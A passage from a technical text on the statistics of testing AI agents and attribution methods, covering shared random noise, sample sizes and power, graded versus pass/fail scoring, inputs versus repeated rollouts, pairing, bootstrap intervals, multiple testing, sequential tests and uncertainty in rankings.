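The saving is greatest for small effects, which are the hardest to detect. In this simple case, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues note, the tester could read the success rates directly from the token probabilities, but this does not work for longer answers.

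The gains in experiments were smaller but still useful. On multiple-choice questions about computer science, comparing Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters took 40% fewer samples with shared noise. For very similar models, the reduction reached 75%. When the models were very different, their scores were hardly correlated and sharing noise made no difference. This suggests that in a deletion test, sharing noise helps most near the start of the curve, where the perturbed prompt is still close to the original.

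An average distance is another matter, because it depends on which original run the tester compares with which perturbed run. Sharing the noise changes these pairs, and with them the expected value. In the next table, the agent originally books A12 with probability 0.6 and otherwise A21, and the distance is exact match on the flight:

| Probability of A12 after the removal | Cross-distance, separate noise | Corrected quantity | Average distance, shared noise |
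|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The cross-distance with separate noise is larger when the probability falls to 0.5 than when it rises to 0.8, but the order reverses with shared noise. More runs won't make the two columns agree, because they estimate different quantities.

With shared noise, the distance is already 0 when nothing changes, so the tester should not subtract the self-divergence or the spread. Subtracting both in the middle row would give 0.20 − 0.48 − 0.50 = −0.78.

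Corvelo Benz and colleagues found the same problem in rankings of language models by win rate, which also depend on pairs of outputs. In an example with three models and two prompts, one model ranks last when the models use separate noise and first when they share it, even with unlimited samples. They suggest the shared-noise ranking may be more intuitive, since no model can win by luck alone.

The coupled distance also depends on the sampler. Suppose a removal changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With shared Gumbel noise, the sampled token changes in 13% of runs. Inverse transform sampling, another standard method, gives each token an interval between 0 and 1 as long as its probability, then picks the token whose interval contains a random number. With shared random numbers, the token changes in 20% of runs, even though the probabilities are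 the same, because the middle token's interval moves as well. Ravfogel and colleagues note that two mechanisms can agree on every distribution and still imply different counterfactuals. A tester who plots coupled distances should therefore state the sampler and use the same one for all attributions.

### Outputs of different lengths

Each noise value is tied to a position in the output, so coupling works only while the two texts stay aligned. If the original reply begins "The flight leaves at nine" and the perturbed one begins "Sure, the flight leaves at nine", the extra tokens shift every later word. The noise that helped select "flight" now applies to another word, and from then on the shared noise is little better than fresh noise. The procedure of McNichols and colleagues also has to draw new noise once the perturbed text is longer than the original.

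This weakens both uses of coupling. For success rates, the covariance shrinks, so the tester saves fewer runs, but the estimate remains correct on average. For distances, an early insertion makes the rest of the two texts differ about as much as two independent runs would, so the measured distance depends partly on where the insertion occurs.

For an agent, the tester can start a new stream of noise at each action, seeded by the action's number. An extra word in one action then doesn't change the noise used for the next, although an extra action still shifts the noise for all later ones. If the environment is also random, for example because tools sometimes fail, the tester has to couple that randomness too. This is possible in a simulator that saves the state of its random number generator, but not on a live website.

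## How many rollouts a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. A test with low power misses most real effects, so a flat stretch on a deletion curve may only mean that the tester ran the agent too few times. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level. They then miss one in five effects of the assumed size and wrongly detect an effect in one in twenty removals that do nothing.

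### Sample sizes for one removal

Let *p* and *p*′ be the success rates before and after a removal. The number of rollouts the tester needs in each condition is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p(1-p)+p'(1-p')\,]}{(p-p')^2}.$$

The two *z* values come from the normal distribution. They are 1.96 for 5% significance and 0.84 for 80% power, so the squared sum is 7.85. The bracket measures how much single runs vary. For a graded measure with standard deviation *σ* in both conditions and a shift of *δ* in its average, the formula becomes

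$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

In both cases, an effect half as large takes about four times as many rollouts.

| Change to detect | Rollouts per condition |
|---|---|
| Success falls from 0.80 to 0.40 | about 20 |
| Success falls from 0.80 to 0.60 | about 79 |
| Success falls from 0.80 to 0.70 | about 290 |
| Success falls from 0.80 to 0.75 | about 1,090 |
| Graded measure shifts by one standard deviation | about 16 |
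| Graded measure shifts by half a standard deviation | about 63 |

These numbers are correct only if the grader makes no errors. If it rejects 20% of correct results and accepts 10% of wrong ones, the 290 rises to about 750.

Robot experiments give similar figures. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, compared two versions of a control program for folding a towel, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of trials. The formula gives 20 trials per version, and the three tests they tried needed 17 to 23. They also ran one program in two versions of a toy kitchen, one of which contained distracting objects more often. The program succeeded in 59% of trials in that kitchen and 68% in the other, and 100 trials in each were not enough to confirm the difference. They calculate that confirming it would take about 500 if those were the true rates,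 while the formula gives 445.

Running too few rollouts also distorts the effects a test finds. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the true effect and sometimes reverse its sign. Suppose a removal lowers the success rate from 0.80 to 0.70 and the tester runs the agent ten times in each condition. The standard error is 0.19, so an observed difference must be at least 0.38 to count as significant, nearly four times the true difference. By the normal approximation, which is rough for ten runs, about 8% of such tests find a significant effect, and in one in twelve of those the removal appears to help the agent.

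### Why graded measures often need fewer runs

A pass/fail result contains less information than a score. Suppose an agent has to issue eight refunds and gets each one right with probability 0.80, independently of the others, and a removal lowers this probability to 0.70. If success means getting all eight right, the success rate falls from 17% to 6%, and detecting the fall takes 126 rollouts per condition. If the tester records the share of correct refunds instead, 37 per condition are enough. The advantage of recording the share nearly disappears when the agent rarely makes mistakes. For a fall from 0.97 to 0.94 per refund, the pass/fail comparison needs 106 rollouts per condition and the share needs 94.

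Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, measured the difference on simulated robot tasks. They compared a pretrained control program with one trained from scratch, using either success or a partial-credit score with six to eight levels. The table gives the number of runs per program before a test could tell the two apart:

| Task | Partial credit | Success only |
|---|---|---|
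| Put fruit away | 10 | 40 |
| Separate fruit | 18 | 77 |
| Put a container away | 33 | 169 |
| Dump vegetables | 38 | 154 |

On a fifth task, neither measure separated the programs within 200 runs. With real robots, the reduction in runs was smaller. For example, the comparison on setting up breakfast needed 12 runs instead of 15. The two measures also measure slightly different things, because a robot can get further through a task without finishing it more often.

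### When a sensitive measure detects the wrong change

The choice of measure should depend on what it detects, not only on how few rollouts it needs. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether an online service had altered a language model in any way, for example by compressing it or adding a hidden watermark to its text. They sampled continuations of 25 short texts from the altered model and the original, about ten per text from each model, and compared the two sets using the maximum mean discrepancy. The test had a median power of 77.4% with a kernel that counts the positions where two outputs have the same token. Exact match had less power, and its power fell quickly as the outputs got longer.

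High sensitivity to token choice is useful for detecting a watermark, which changes the words a model picks but may not change the meaning. In a deletion test, that sensitivity can cause an input that affects only style to rank highly. Rauba and colleagues advise against BLEU and ROUGE in their test partly for this reason.

Suppose removing an instruction to be polite shifts the average embedding distance by one standard deviation, while removing the travel date lowers success from 0.80 to 0.60. Detecting the first effect takes 16 rollouts per condition and detecting the second takes 79, but only the date affects whether the customer gets the right flight. The tester should decide which changes matter before comparing sample sizes. Higher statistical power is a good reason to choose partial credit over pass/fail scoring if both measure progress on the same task, but it doesn't justify replacing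 task success with an embedding distance.

### The cost of a whole curve

Comparing 5 attribution methods on 100 inputs, with 20 deletion steps per input and 10 rollouts per step, requires 100,000 rollouts. At 426,000 tokens per rollout, the average in the coding experiments described earlier, they would use 42.6 billion tokens. Runs on the intact inputs add only 1,000 rollouts if all methods share them.

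Methods can also share some of the perturbed rollouts. The last step removes every unit, so it is the same for all five methods, and sharing it saves 4,000 rollouts. Two methods can share any other step at which they have removed the same set of units, even in a different order.

To compare methods, the tester should base the sample size on the difference between their areas and doesn't need 80% power at every step. The area averages over the curve, so much of the random error at separate steps cancels out.

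### More inputs or more rollouts per input

Let *d*ᵢⱼ be the difference between two methods' areas on input *i* in repetition *j*, where one repetition runs every point of both curves once. It has three parts:

$$d_{ij}=\mu+b_i+e_{ij}.$$

Here *μ* is the average difference that the tester wants to know, *b*ᵢ is how much input *i* departs from it, and *e*ᵢⱼ is sampling noise. Let *s*_b² be the variance of *b*ᵢ and *s*_w² the variance of *e*ᵢⱼ. Averaging *m* repetitions on one input divides only the noise by *m*. Averaging over *N* independent inputs then divides both parts by *N*, which gives

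$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{s_b^2}{N}+\frac{s_w^2}{Nm}.$$

The total number of rollouts is proportional to *Nm*, so fixing the total also fixes the second term. The first term shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so one rollout per point on as many inputs as possible gives the lowest variance.

For example, let *s*_b² = 0.04 and *s*_w² = 0.16:

| Inputs | Rollouts per point | Variance | Standard error | Difference detectable with 80% power |
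|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00020 | 0.014 | 0.040 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.00024 | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00056 | 0.024 | 0.066 |
| 100 | no limit | 0.00040 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

The first three rows use the same number of rollouts. Even unlimited rollouts on 100 inputs are less precise than a single rollout per point on 1,000 inputs.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the same split to plan comparisons of language models. Solved for the number of inputs needed to detect an average difference of *δ*, the formula is

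$$N=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(s_b^2+s_w^2/m)}{\delta^2}.$$

In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Those figures are too high because the example sets *s*_b² to 1/9, while its own assumptions give 1/12. The correct values are 12.9 and 6.8 points. Using the same total number of answers, but with one answer to each of 1,980 questions, would reduce the detectable difference to 4.1 points.

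A small pilot study with two rollouts per input is enough for a first estimate of both variances. The differences between rollouts on the same input give *s*_w². The variance of the per-input averages estimates *s*_b² + *s*_w²/2, so subtracting half of *s*_w² gives an estimate of *s*_b².

If the planned analysis is too complicated for a power formula, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The tester assumes an effect, generates many artificial data sets of the planned size from it, and runs the planned test on each. The power is the share of data sets in which the test finds a significant effect in the right direction. Calculating an experiment's power afterwards from its observed effect is unsound, because an exaggerated effect makes the experiment look more powerful than it was.

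Lowering the temperature does not replace collecting more data. Miller considers true-or-false questions where the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the normal temperature, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the sampling noise is 1/6. At temperature 0, the noise disappears but the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total variance of a single answer is 1/4 at both temperatures, but at temperature 0 the tester can no longer reduce it by repeating the questions. Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature 0 didn't make the overall scores of the agents they tested more stable. For one agent, the standard deviation of the score across ten runs of the benchmark rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

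### When repeated runs are worth it

A tester may not have enough inputs to run many of them once each, for example with only 30 recorded failures or a benchmark of fixed size. Repetition is then the only way to reduce the variance, and it can help a lot. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that when two language models answer the same questions, sampling noise usually exceeds the variation between questions. In a comparison of two training runs of a coding model that started from the same checkpoint, the standard error from sampling was about six times the one from the choice of tasks, which corresponds to *s*_w² ≈ 36 *s*_b². With that ratio, the variance from 100 inputs run ten times each is only 24% higher than from 1,000 inputs run once, compared with 180% higher in the example above. It is unknown whether areas under deletion curves behave like Wang's scores, which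 is another reason to run a pilot.

New inputs may also take a lot of work, for example if each one needs its own mock reservation system. Let *c* be the cost of preparing an input, divided by the cost of running both curves once. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest at

$$m=\sqrt{c\,\frac{s_w^2}{s_b^2}}.$$

With the variances from the table, the best number of rollouts per point is 2 if *c* = 1 and 10 if *c* = 25.

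The full correction described earlier needs at least two rollouts per point, because it subtracts the self-divergence and the spread, which both compare rollouts on the same input. In the table above, this raises the variance only from 0.00020 to 0.00024. If the tester needs the self-divergence only as a reference value, repeating the intact runs on some of the inputs is enough.

Other measures are biased when *m* is small, and adding inputs reduces the noise but not the bias. Suppose a tester records the absolute difference between the success rates before and after a removal, and both true rates are 0.80. With one rollout per condition, the recorded difference is 1 whenever exactly one of the two runs succeeds. This happens in 32% of cases, so the average is 0.32 when it should be 0. With ten rollouts per condition, it is still about 0.14. The signed difference is unbiased. The Jensen–Shannon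 effect size of Rauba and colleagues has a similar upward bias, so it also needs repeated rollouts.

### Pairing and clustering

The variance formula assumes that both methods explain the same inputs. This pairing removes the variation that the two methods share, such as the fact that some prompts affect the agent more than others. Wang illustrates the gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of language models:

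| Comparison | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

If the outcome on each input is yes or no, Card and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the inputs on which the two methods disagree. Suppose the tester removes the top-ranked unit from 100 prompts. Following method A's ranking changes the booking in 60 of them, and following method B's changes it in 48. If the groups were independent, this difference would not be significant (*p* = 0.09). But in 40 prompts the booking changes under both methods, so A alone changes it in 20 and B alone in 8. McNemar's statistic is

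$$\chi^2=\frac{(20-8)^2}{20+8}=5.1,$$

which gives *p* = 0.02.

Repeated rollouts on one input don't count as separate observations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one agent configuration led another by 0.054 on five tasks.

One task, with a lead of 0.300, accounted for more than the whole difference. If the tasks count equally, the other configuration was slightly ahead on the remaining four. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* then ran each configuration three times and averaged the repeats, which gives five paired observations, one per task. With five observations, a difference has to exceed 2.78 standard errors to be significant. Treating the runs as fifteen observations would wrongly lower this threshold to 2.14 and make the standard error too small.

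Inputs can also depend on each other, for example when ten of them come from the same customer. Miller reports standard errors for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions provided only about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would. For such data, a new customer or passage adds more information than another input from an existing one.

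### Steps that share original rollouts

The points on a single curve are not independent either. Each one compares perturbed runs with the same original runs, so if the agent happened to do unusually well in the original runs, every point on the curve is too high. Let *v* be the variance of success in a single run, *m*₀ the number of original rollouts and *m* the number of perturbed rollouts at each of *K* steps. If *v* is the same at every step, the area on one input has a variance of about

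$$\frac{v}{m_0}+\frac{v}{Km}.$$

With *v* = 0.16, *K* = 20 and ten rollouts everywhere, the standard error is 0.13. Treating the 20 steps as independent gives 0.04, less than a third of the correct value.

If every method uses the same original rollouts, they all share the error from those rollouts. For success rates, this error cancels when the tester subtracts one method's curve from another's, so the comparison depends only on the perturbed runs. For distances between outputs, the error cancels only partly, but sharing the original rollouts still helps.

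Resampling by input, a form of the bootstrap, accounts for all these dependencies. The tester randomly draws *N* inputs from the original *N* with replacement, keeping all the rollouts, steps and methods for each drawn input. The tester then recomputes the average areas and the differences between them, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences forms a 95% confidence interval. If the inputs come in groups, the tester should draw whole groups instead. With only five inputs or groups, the interval is unreliable.

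### Many tests and early stopping

Five methods form ten pairs. If all five are equally good and every pair is tested at the 5% level, at least one pair will appear to differ in roughly 29% of studies. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each pair to 0.005, and keeping 80% power per pair then takes about 1.7 times as much data. Testing every pair at each of 20 steps would mean 200 tests and about 2.6 times the original data. It is therefore better to choose one comparison in advance, such as the area, and to treat differences at single steps as exploratory.

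Testers who add rollouts until a result becomes significant are also running extra tests. Five equally spaced checks at the 5% level raise the false positive rate to about 14%. Snyder and colleagues confirmed in simulations in 2025 that repeatedly applying a test designed for a fixed sample size produces too many false positives.

Sequential tests allow the tester to stop early without this problem. The 2026 test by Snyder and colleagues starts with an evidence score of 1. Applied to a removal, it compares one intact run with one perturbed run at a time, with results *r* and *r*′ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the score by

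$$1+\xi\,(r-r').$$

The factor *ξ* lies between 0 and 1 and may depend only on earlier results. The tester stops and concludes that the removal did harm when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the significance level of 5%. If the removal does no harm, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With *ξ* = 0.5, eight pairs in which only the intact run succeeds are enough to reach 20, provided there are no pairs in which only the run with the removal succeeds.

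To compare two attribution methods, the tester can scale their areas on each new input to lie between 0 and 1 and use them as *r* and *r*′. The test requires independent pairs, so repeated runs on a few inputs don't add evidence about other inputs. It also requires a measure with known bounds, so it can't use the drop in log-probability, which is unbounded.

### Uncertainty in the ranking

A table of average areas with one error bar per method can hide a clear difference. Suppose two methods have average areas of 0.50 and 0.47 on 200 inputs, each with a 95% interval of ±0.04. The intervals overlap, but if the two methods' areas have a correlation of 0.95 across inputs, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.03 ± 0.013, which excludes zero. Wang makes the same point about rankings of language models. Two similar models can be easy to tell apart but hard to compare with a third, and one error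 bar per model cannot show both.

The tester can instead derive a range of ranks for each method from the corrected tests of all pairs. A method's best possible rank is one more than the number of methods significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of methods minus the number significantly worse than it. Suppose that, among five methods, A and B are significantly better than D and E, C is significantly better than E, and no other pair differs significantly.

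| Method | Possible ranks |
|---|---|
| A | 1–3 |
| B | 1–3 |
| C | 1–4 |
| D | 3–5 |
| E | 4–5 |

The data then don't identify a best method, although one of the five must have the highest average area.

The tester can also resample the inputs and report how often each method comes first. This share is easy to misread as the probability that the method is best. If two methods are equally good, about one study in five will still show one of them coming first in at least 90% of the resamples.
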